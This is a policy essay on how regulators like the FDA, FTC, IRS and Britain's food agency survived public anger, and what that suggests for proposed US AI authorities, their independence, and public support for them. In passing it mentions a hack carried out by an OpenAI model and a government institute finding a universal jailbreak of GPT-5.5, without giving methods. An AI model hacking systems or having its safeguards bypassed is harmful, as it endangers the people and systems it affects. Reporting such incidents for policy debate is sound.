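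On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand people protested at the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them, as the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) recounts in *Impure Science*. Most belonged to ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. They wanted access to any drug that had passed its first safety trials, an end to trials that gave some patients a placebo, and places in trials for women, drug users and people of color. The group insisted it was "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025). But first-stage trials rarely show whether a drug works, so the group's demand would have given patients many drugs before anyone knew whether they worked.

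The activists' allies included the Heritage Foundation and the *Wall Street Journal*, which had long campaigned against the FDA's power to demand proof that drugs worked. ACT UP accepted their help but had a different aim, because its members needed to know which drugs would keep them alive.

The activists therefore taught themselves how drug trials work. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, listed every term he didn't understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. When activists met FDA officials two weeks after the protest, they raised a handful of priorities rather than all forty of their demands. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how activists later gained votes on the committees that oversaw publicly funded AIDS trials, and seats at the meetings where outside advisers considered new drugs for the FDA.

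AIDS activists' best argument was that strict trial rules made the results less reliable. If joining a trial was the only way to get a drug, patients would lie to qualify, share pills with people on the placebo, or drop out when they discovered they were on the placebo themselves. In June 1989 Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, accepted this argument and backed a "parallel track", which would give experimental drugs to people who couldn't join a trial. The problem may have been smaller than activists claimed, since blood tests in a large AZT trial that ended that summer found very little sharing.

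In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on an indirect measure, such as a rise in immune cells. The company still had to show that patients benefited, but it could do so after the drug went on sale.

Some activists soon thought they had won too much. *Access Versus Answers* (Harrington, 1996) criticises the drug company Roche for never carrying out the follow-up studies it had promised for one of the first drugs approved this way. When Roche sought early approval for another drug in 1994, Harrington's organisation and three others asked the FDA not to invite the application yet. Other activists denounced them, but Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials to 3,000 patients. Abbott ran a trial that the activists had designed, which showed that the company's drug halved the risk of death over six months in people with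 advanced AIDS.

The later record of accelerated approval is mixed. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that the FDA used it 278 times between 1992 and 2021, and that it brought patients several important treatments early. But in 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug priced at $56,000 a year, on such uncertain evidence that three of its outside advisers resigned. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their original deadlines. Congress responded that year by giving the agency power to withdraw unproven drugs faster and to require that follow-up trials be under way before approval.

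*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of faster approval on about 179,000 people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Early access added about 76,000 years of life in total, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. However, three approvals accounted for two-thirds of the gain, and only 45 percent of the patients received a drug for a use in which it was shown to extend life.

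### The Federal Trade Commission as "national nanny"

The FDA's critics wanted it to approve more drugs, while most of the FTC's critics wanted it to make fewer rules. The FTC's commissioners still had for-cause protection at the time.

In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting television advertising to children. Westen (2006), who was in charge of developing the plan, describes it in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The commission would ban all advertising to children too young to understand that someone was selling them something. It would also ban advertisements to older children for the sugary foods worst for their teeth, and make the sellers of other sugary products pay for messages about nutrition.

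A *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the FTC into "a great national nanny". Industry raised $16 million to fight it, equal to a quarter of the agency's budget. Westen thinks putting all the proposals in one package was a mistake because it united makers of cereal, sweets and toys with broadcasters and farmers. Even cigarette companies joined, fearing they would be next.

Businesses with other complaints then asked Congress for help. Funeral directors objected to a proposed rule that they list their prices, and in late 1979 the House voted two to one to stop it. In *Stoning the National Nanny* (Pertschuk, 1981), Michael Pertschuk, the FTC's chairman, admits that he had treated the agency as if it really were independent and neglected the members of Congress who controlled its budget. By his account, one of them, Joseph Early of Massachusetts, asked what the FTC had ever done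 for the people of Worcester. Pertschuk's staff searched three days of the local newspaper and found fifteen advertisements for discounts and other benefits that the agency's work had made possible. A year later Early praised the commission.

Public anger also helped save the FTC. Unions, consumer groups and organisations of older people defended it, and the funeral vote gave them a cause that voters easily understood. Nearly a hundred newspapers ran editorials criticising Congress, and the television programme *60 Minutes* showed senators championing one industry after another. President Carter promised to veto any bill that crippled the agency. Pertschuk was not a neutral witness, but he cites polls in which a growing minority worried about too much regulation, while a large majority worried about business influence on government.

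Congress still let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency closed for a day at the start of May 1980. The law that followed barred the FTC from using unfairness as a ground for restricting children's advertising. The law also let the two houses of Congress together veto any FTC rule, until the courts struck that power down a few years later.

The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981, after President Reagan had chosen a new chairman. It did so partly for political reasons and partly because the staff couldn't write a workable rule, though they had concluded that young children were deceived. Very young children made up about half the audience of only one programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. A ban that covered Saturday morning cartoons would have had to include programmes with audiences that were more than 80 percent older viewers.

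The FTC survived, as did a narrower version of its funeral rule. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott, comparing three FTC rulemakings, notes that Congress enthusiastically supported the 2003 rule letting people block telemarketers' calls. The agency could still make popular rules, but it had lost much of its power to protect children from advertising, even though its staff thought the problem was real.

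### The American tax service

The IRS always has critics because almost nobody enjoys paying tax, but in the 1990s it also had specific failures to answer for. It had spent $4 billion on computers that couldn't work together, according to *IRS*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, and Congress's auditors had criticised it in more than 40 reports.

The Senate Finance Committee, chaired by Republican William Roth, turned these complaints into a national scandal. At hearings in September 1997 and spring 1998, taxpayers described ruinous treatment, and IRS employees accused their managers of misconduct. Congress then passed the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 with large majorities from both parties.

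Congress meant the law to make the IRS fairer without ending its work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*, the law required officials to investigate before seizing property and to follow new review procedures when they collected by other means. Managers could no longer judge employees by how much they collected. The law also gave the IRS commissioner a five-year term, which made the job somewhat less political.

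Some of the most damaging accusations turned out to be weak. Congressional auditors could not substantiate the whistleblowers' claims, mostly because the agency's records were so poor (Government Executive's *IRS whistleblower claims can't be proved*, 1999). They separately investigated charges by four employees, found no evidence for them, and concluded that the accusers hadn't known all the circumstances (Government Executive's *Report finds no evidence for claims of IRS misconduct*, 2000). But the hearings had some basis. Roth pointed out in his reply to the auditors that the IRS had itself concluded in two reports that its collectors had committed serious abuses (Senate Finance Committee's *Roth Statement on GAO Report*).

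Enforcement then collapsed. Between 1996 and 1999, property seizures fell from 10,000 a year to 161, and levies, which take money from wages or bank accounts, fell by 86 percent. Enforcement revenue fell by $5 billion, or 13 percent (Government Executive's *IRS tries to stop the reform pendulum*, 2000). Senator Kent Conrad called this an overreaction, and Roth said that nothing in the law required the agency to stop enforcing.

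These figures cover the period of both the hearings and the law, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed. New procedures take time to learn, and employees who had watched their colleagues denounced on television had good reason to avoid seizing anyone's house. Weaker enforcement didn't guarantee fairer treatment. The Senate Finance Committee later heard that the IRS still broke the law or its own procedures a third of the time when it seized property or placed a legal claim on it. The stakes were as unequal as in the classic account of capture, since people facing seizure had far more to lose than any other taxpayer had to gain from stricter collection.

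### Britain after mad cow disease

Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had conflicting duties. It had to promote the interests of farmers and food companies while protecting the public from unsafe food, as the European Environment Agency explains. For years ministers assured people that beef from herds affected by bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably given people a fatal brain disease.

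Trust in official advice collapsed. *The Independent* reported a poll in which three out of four people didn't trust ministers or their advisory committees to tell the truth about beef. In another survey, more than two-thirds thought the influence of food producers had led to a policy against consumers' interests, so the complaint was about whose interests the experts served.

Consumer groups and the Labour Party, then in opposition, took up the idea of a separate food agency. After a clash in Parliament over an allegedly suppressed report on meat hygiene, Labour asked an outside adviser how such an agency should look, as the adviser recalls in Times Higher Education's *Crumbs of comfort*. Labour won the 1997 election, Parliament passed the necessary law in 1999, and the Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000.

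The new agency took over food safety but not the promotion of farming. It works at arm's length from ministers, under a board that must put consumers first. By law it must consult the public and make its decisions and the information behind them accessible. The board has met in public from the beginning, according to the Food Standards Agency's *Our history*.

John Krebs, the first chairman of Britain's Food Standards Agency, writes in *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency* that the agency increased public trust in food safety. Elsewhere he cites the agency's annual surveys and a 2003 study in which British confidence in food safety was the highest of six European countries. Krebs had an interest in this conclusion, and trust might have recovered anyway as the crisis faded. Still, people evidently didn't reject the agency for being less political than the ministry.

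Openness did not settle every dispute. In 2002 the agency worked with interested groups to plan for the possibility that BSE had infected sheep, but the European Commission initially rejected the resulting proposals (Rothstein 2003, *Precautionary Bans or Sacrificial Lambs?*). The agency was popular, but in 2010 a new government still moved its nutrition policy work in England to the health department.

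### What made reform possible?

| | Specific complaint | What most critics wanted | Main damage to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Slow access to AIDS drugs | Faster access to drugs that worked | Some drugs stayed on sale for years without proof |
| FTC | Rules that threatened particular industries | Fewer rules | No rule on children's advertising |
| IRS | Harsh treatment of taxpayers | Fairer collection, and often less of it | A collapse in enforcement |
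| British food safety | False reassurance about beef | Safe food and honest advice | Little at first |

In all four cases the critics had a specific complaint, which gave officials or lawmakers something to fix. Regulators can widen access to a drug, and a board can open its meetings, but no similar change would address a general belief that experts are corrupt. There was also general hostility in these cases. Pertschuk writes that by 1979 the House would pass almost anything labelled regulatory reform. In June 1998 the House voted to abolish the whole tax code by the end of 2002. A specific complaint may help mainly by giving moderate politicians an alternative to abolition.

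Whether the critics needed an agency's service seems to explain more about how well the agency worked after reform than about whether it survived. People with AIDS needed reliable drugs, so when the FDA's standards slipped, some of the activists who had pushed for faster approvals began to demand evidence. British consumers needed safe food. Cereal companies, by contrast, didn't need an effective FTC, and few of the people angry at the IRS wanted it to collect more. An agency could survive without critics who needed it, as the FTC did with other defenders, but then the winners had little reason to repair what the reform had broken.

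Reform also required someone with the power to change the rules. Congress could amend the founding laws of the FTC and the IRS, and in Britain an election brought in a government committed to a new agency. The FDA could make most of its concessions itself. An agency is also more willing to concede when the legislature can act. Pertschuk became much more attentive once Congress threatened his budget. If an agency is so insulated that lawmakers can't correct it, abolition could be the only outlet left for public anger.

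Insulation from politicians was not the main complaint in any of these cases. The FTC's opponents called its commissioners unelected bureaucrats, but they asked Congress to stop particular rules. The IRS and British reforms insulated officials further, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public resents insulation itself.

An AI authority could copy the FDA's approach by giving some users early access to a system while testing continued. But a patient who took an unproven AIDS drug mostly risked his own health, whereas the user of a dangerous AI system might endanger other people. The authority would therefore have less room to compromise on the most dangerous systems, where a refusal might cause the most anger.

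### A ministry that made concessions and still closed

We can't draw a general rule from four cases chosen because the service survived. If 80 percent of reformed agencies had faced a specific complaint from critics who wanted the service to work, but so had 80 percent of abolished agencies, we couldn't use those conditions to predict which agencies survive. A proper test would start with every agency that faced organised anger, including those that closed.

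Critics of the British agriculture ministry had a specific complaint and wanted food protection to work, and Parliament could change the law. The ministry also made concessions. It set up a consumer panel in 1990, and in 1995 a national meat hygiene service took over inspections from local councils. Yet the ministry lost responsibility for food safety in 2000, and the government replaced the ministry itself in 2001, after an epidemic of foot-and-mouth disease in farm animals. In *The Food Standards Agency*, Flynn, Carson and colleagues say the ministry lost responsibility for food safety partly because it could not reassure consumers or the food industry after a decade of controversies.

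The conditions that helped the FDA were therefore not enough, probably because the ministry's critics objected to its combination of duties, which better behaviour couldn't change. As long as its officials had to help farmers sell beef, the public had reason to doubt their assurances that the beef was safe. The US Congress had dealt with a similar conflict in 1974 by abolishing the Atomic Energy Commission and separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. An AI authority that also had to help its country's AI companies grow would start with the same weakness.

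## What AI authorities have been proposed, and how independent could they be?

Several American AI bills would put AI safety inside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business grow. Britain did the opposite with food safety, taking it away from a ministry that also promoted farming. Other proposals would create a new agency or let the industry regulate itself under official supervision. The proposed powers vary widely, but under nearly all of these plans the president could dismiss the person with the power to stop a dangerous model.

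### The bills in Congress

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The under secretary would write rules for companies that train the most advanced models and license private "independent verification organisations" to check them. A company would have to hire a verifier if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The under secretary could raise these thresholds, exempting some companies, but not lower them below the levels in the law.

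A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, but it would depend on the government for its licence. It could lose the licence if a model it had checked proved too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and the company had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to report what they find. The bill defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. Weighing the two is partly a political judgement, and the bill would leave much of it to private firms.

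A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, so the secretary could stop a model for 135 days before having to make a fresh finding of danger. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

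These limits protect companies from a secretary who acts too readily, but they wouldn't help if the secretary ignored a verifier's warning because the president wanted the model released. The bill does give a role to state attorneys general, whom the president doesn't control. They could choose to receive reports and referrals, and could sue companies that broke the reporting and verification rules. They couldn't suspend a model, but a secretary who buried a warning would know that the attorneys general might have seen it. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own new obligations in these areas.

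The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed in July by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would instead set up an AI Risk Board inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. Five senior officials, including the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), would each choose at least one member, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The board would work out which abilities make a model dangerous and recommend good practice. Companies would have to give the NSA access to a new model at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, but they would not have to follow the security advice they got back.

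Warner's board would have some insulation, because members would serve terms of up to three years and the board would fill its own vacancies. But the commerce secretary could get around this, because the secretary would decide whether each new member could see classified information, and anyone restricted would have to leave. The secretary would gain less from abusing this power, however, without being able to choose the replacement. Warner later proposed an AI Safety Board, also inside the Commerce Department, but opponents blocked it on September 29.

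Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating another bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

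Other bills would use existing departments. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes one by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Another, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, links the demand for shutdown powers to a hack by an OpenAI model. Trahan defends choosing the Commerce Department by arguing that the public could see the work there, whereas security agencies would bury it.

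### Proposals for a new regulator

Sunstein's commission would have broader powers than Warner's board. Besides making rules and issuing emergency orders, it could fine companies and require regular reports from them. Sunstein is unsure whether it should also license AI companies or take its funding from them. Industry funding would free it from Congress's annual budget vote, but could make it depend on the companies it regulates. Such funding also wouldn't protect the commission from a hostile leader, who could turn down money, as the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did.

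Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026) that AI depends on markets for data, cloud computing and search that Congress never properly regulated. They therefore propose an agency that would enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as safety testing. A broad remit might win the agency supporters who care little about catastrophic risks, but it would give more industries a reason to oppose it, as happened with the Federal Trade Commission's plan for children's advertising.

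Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on AI until a new cabinet agency is in place, while the Treasury wants a regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by their fees. Gadinis reports that this regulator would answer to a Treasury official.

| Proposal | Place in government | Main power over AI models |
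|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary can suspend a model in an emergency |
| Warner's July bill | Board inside NIST | Companies must give the NSA access 21 days before release |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Federal office, details unsettled | Can block unsafe models, subject to court challenge |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Department of Homeland Security | Can order a model shut down |
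| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department | Tests advanced models |
| Sunstein's commission | New agency with five members | Emergency orders, fines and perhaps licences |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency | New expert agency | Enforces rules on safety testing |
| Sanders's plan | New cabinet agency | Pause on AI until the agency is in place |
| Treasury's plan | Industry body under a Treasury official | Would depend on the law behind it |

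Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills soon. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 and had moved no further by early September. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, after the midterm elections, and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The new version includes an Office of AI Security, which may answer a complaint in *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July text created the under secretary's post in a single line of its definitions, even though that official would have 180 days to write several sets of rules. Semafor described the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

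### Why a powerful AI authority can't easily be independent

Since *Slaughter*, the president can generally dismiss officials who exercise executive power, including anyone who writes binding AI rules or orders a company to withdraw a model. The Federal Reserve is an exception because of its history, which an AI authority wouldn't share.

Congress may still be able to protect a body that only advises, because the Court didn't settle the status of officials whose work isn't executive. The board Warner proposed in July comes close to this. But the board probably couldn't keep its most unusual protection, the right to fill its own vacancies, if Congress gave it power to block models. The Constitution lets only the president, department heads and the courts appoint officials with significant federal power. Congress therefore has to choose between a fairly independent advisory board and a regulator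 with real power that answers to the president.

Congress could make the choice less stark by separating testing from deciding. An advisory board could publish its findings about a model, and an official who answers to the president could decide how to respond. The decision would stay under political control, but voters would know what the experts had advised. Warner's July bill doesn't go that far, since it would let the commerce secretary close the board's meetings to protect classified or commercial information.

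Congress could also try to protect a lower-ranking decision-maker from dismissal, since *Slaughter* didn't settle whether it may do so. The FRONTIER Act's under secretary might qualify, because another official appoints them, but the July text doesn't include that protection. Adding it wouldn't be enough, because the secretary would hold the power to suspend models.

### Could a president's promise replace legal protection?

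Sunstein's suggestion that a president publicly promise to dismiss commissioners only for cause has a precedent in the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law that created the SEC never gave its commissioners for-cause protection, yet presidents acted for decades as though it had. In 2010 the Supreme Court decided a case on the assumption that the commissioners were protected. An unwritten rule can therefore last a long time if both parties expect to benefit from it.

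An AI commission would have no such tradition behind it. A president's promise not to fire commissioners would bind only him, and they would probably serve into the next president's term. The promise would also be weakest when the commission was about to block something he badly wanted, because he would then be most tempted to fire them. Breaking it could do him little political harm, and Trump dismissed commissioners even when a statute protected them. A promise might make a president hesitate if he already respected the commission's independence, but it would do little to restrain him otherwise.

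### Could a private board do the job?

Gadinis would keep the standard-setter out of government so that the president can't control it. He argues that AI companies already have many of the necessary procedures. Every major developer publishes a safety framework that lists the abilities that would stop a launch, and Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But nobody independent checks that companies follow their own procedures. Gadinis wants an outside standards board and auditors because he doesn't think a company's own board can do this. He cites OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to restrain the chief executive but failed when it came into conflict with him.

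The members of the international accounting standards board gave up their jobs at firms and took salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. But this success depended on governments. The American securities regulator forced the board to become independent by refusing to recognise its rules until it did, and companies follow the standards because the law requires them to.

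Ramzanali and Lenhart raise the same difficulty about a FINRA for AI, which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in summer 2026. They argue that FINRA works because it enforces laws that Congress passed and because the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. Federal courts have also tied FINRA's legitimacy to that supervision. If federal law makes companies obey a private AI board, the courts may therefore require a public supervisor, whose leaders the president can dismiss. Without such a law, a company can ignore the board when obeying it would be expensive.

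Two arrangements could limit a president's control over an AI authority. Regulators from several countries share the veto over who sits on the accounting board, so no single president controls it, and an AI board could copy this. States could also give the standards legal force, because the president can't dismiss state officials. Illinois will soon require the most advanced developers to hire independent auditors, and California is setting up a system to approve organisations that verify AI risks. But Thune's bill would override state AI laws, so states couldn't rely on any law it covered.

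A private system would also take time to build. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that there isn't yet a market of independent firms able to check advanced models, so the government would have to do the work at first. Under its plan, private firms could take over later, but only with government approval. The government would therefore be in charge during the authority's first years, when agencies seem most vulnerable.

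### Trump's alternative

President Trump rejects the idea that AI needs a new regulator. On September 14, 2026, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already has tremendous power over AI companies. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Trump insists he alone should have authority to regulate AI, whereas Thune thinks "Congress has a job to do".

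Trump's claim about existing powers has some basis, because the government has already acted on AI models without waiting for Congress to create a new agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models temporarily in June 2026, after the Commerce Department applied export controls to them on national security grounds. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The episode also counts against the simplest version of the rival argument about capture, that companies get their way once a president controls their regulator.

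However, the administration lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies fixed a danger, persuaded officials that there wasn't one, or offered something in return. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules. The FRONTIER Act would make much of it public. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, which must include reasons and go to Congress.

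In September the administration also signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies. Such agreements are quick to make and need no vote in Congress, but they work only while the companies want to cooperate and the president wants to hold them to their commitments.

### What happened to the existing AI institutes?

The United States, Britain and the European Union already have public bodies that study or supervise advanced AI, all under political leaders. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes, and also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The administration could make both changes without a vote in Congress.

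Lawmakers from both parties now want to give the center a legal basis. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill by Obernolte to do this. A broader draft published that month would have the commerce secretary appoint the center's director and would limit the center to voluntary standards, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A statute would make the center harder to close, but a new secretary could still redirect its work by choosing a new director.

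Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It still does serious testing. Gadinis reports that it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a "universal jailbreak" (a general method of bypassing the model's safeguards), and published the result. This shows that an institute under ministers can embarrass a powerful company, at least a foreign one. Publishing a finding that its own ministers wanted to keep quiet would be harder.

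In both countries, a new government changed the institute's priorities without any popular campaign against the institute. Neither institute had the power to block a model, so we can't infer from these cases how the public would treat an institute with that power.

The European Union's AI Office has more formal power behind it, because the EU's AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the Office. But the Office is a department of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, which protects the Office from a single hostile prime minister but not from the commissioners themselves, who also want European AI companies to grow. Voters don't elect the commissioners, so the Office could attract complaints about unelected power even though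 it isn't independent of its superiors.

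## Would populist anger at technology companies support a strong AI regulator?

Many American populists are now angry at AI companies rather than at the officials who might regulate them. They could give an AI authority the organised supporters that the Office of Technology Assessment lacked when Congress closed it. So far they have helped defeat a freeze on state AI laws and stop data centres. But their best-known leaders mostly ask for bans, lawsuits and ordinary government departments rather than a body that presidents can't control.

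### What each group fears

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, talks mostly about children and workers. In September 2025 he chaired a hearing at which parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides, and a month later he and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning AI companions for minors. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, objects to the companies' power. He has complained that opening a nail salon in Washington involves more restrictions than building advanced AI. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

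Senator Bernie Sanders fears that AI will make a few billionaires richer at workers' expense. His committee staff estimated in 2025 that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate is weak evidence because the staff relied on ChatGPT's assessment of which jobs AI could do, but the fear behind it is common. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) reports that young union members in Michigan told Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser, that they were anxious about the careers they were starting. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI.

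AI safety organisations worry most about people losing control of the technology. They usually focus on the few most advanced models, which most parents and union members have little reason to think about.

These fears call for different laws. A ban on AI companions for children wouldn't slow the development of superintelligence, and a licence for advanced models wouldn't save a call-centre worker's job. If Congress created an authority to deal only with catastrophic risks, much of the coalition would have little reason to defend it.

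### Where the coalition has acted

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Bannon and Hawley opposed the freeze, as did unions, children's groups and seventeen Republican governors. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who proposed the removal, argued that states were protecting children and musicians while Congress had failed to.

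The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it once he was clearly going to lose. The senators also only had to agree to leave state laws alone, not to choose a regulator or decide what it should do. The dispute continued in December 2025, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The coalition's clearest common demands are in a September 16, 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which campaigns for AI regulation. Twenty organisations signed it, none of them unions. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, several AI safety groups and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits of advanced models,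 and freedom for states to add stricter rules.

The signatories insisted that "the government, not AI companies" should set the standards, but they didn't say which part of the government. They didn't ask for a new agency or for any rule to protect the regulator from presidential control. Leaving these questions open probably made the letter easier to sign.

Congress has not yet done what they asked. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. AI executives signed a voluntary accord with Trump instead.

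### Did AI matter in the November elections?

Voters had their most direct say on data centres. Local ballots included 41 measures on the subject, and opponents of development won 40. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Republican and Democratic areas voted similarly, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes.

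AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two rival networks of political funds. Leading the Future, whose main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

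The largest AI bet on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two funds spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October, before the results, that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

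These defeats don't show that voters punished opponents of regulation. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans either network backed in close races lost. In Florida, for example, Public First spent about $857,000 on a Republican who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats. But *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters cared most about the economy, and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1 percent named AI as what drove their vote.

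A June primary in New York is slightly better evidence, because both leading candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and also wanted to pause data-centre construction. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes an ally of Bores who said Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Supporting AI regulation evidently didn't prevent a candidate from winning in this Democratic district, but the race is weak evidence about Republican primaries.

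### What do the polls ask?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, according to a comparison of five national polls from 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

| Pollster and date | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | AI companies should slow or stop development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
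| Quinnipiac, September | Companies should slow or stop developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled people within ten days of each other, but their results differ by 22 points. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Quinnipiac asked about a pause that would end once someone had checked the systems, which is easier to accept than a slowdown with no stated purpose or end.

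Most voters in both parties also want more regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 65 percent think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 percent of voters in a Fox News poll that May called federal action extremely or very urgent. Buchanan's finding suggests that very few of them based their vote on the issue.

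### Strict rules or a new agency?

Americans support government testing of AI systems by large margins, even after they hear the case against it. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 people who were given short briefings and arguments for both sides. Most found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. But 79 percent wanted AI that makes important decisions, for instance in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use.

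Other pollsters asked about advanced models. The Miami Herald reports on a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) covers 750 Republican voters. The table also includes an October 2026 report of a Harris poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies.

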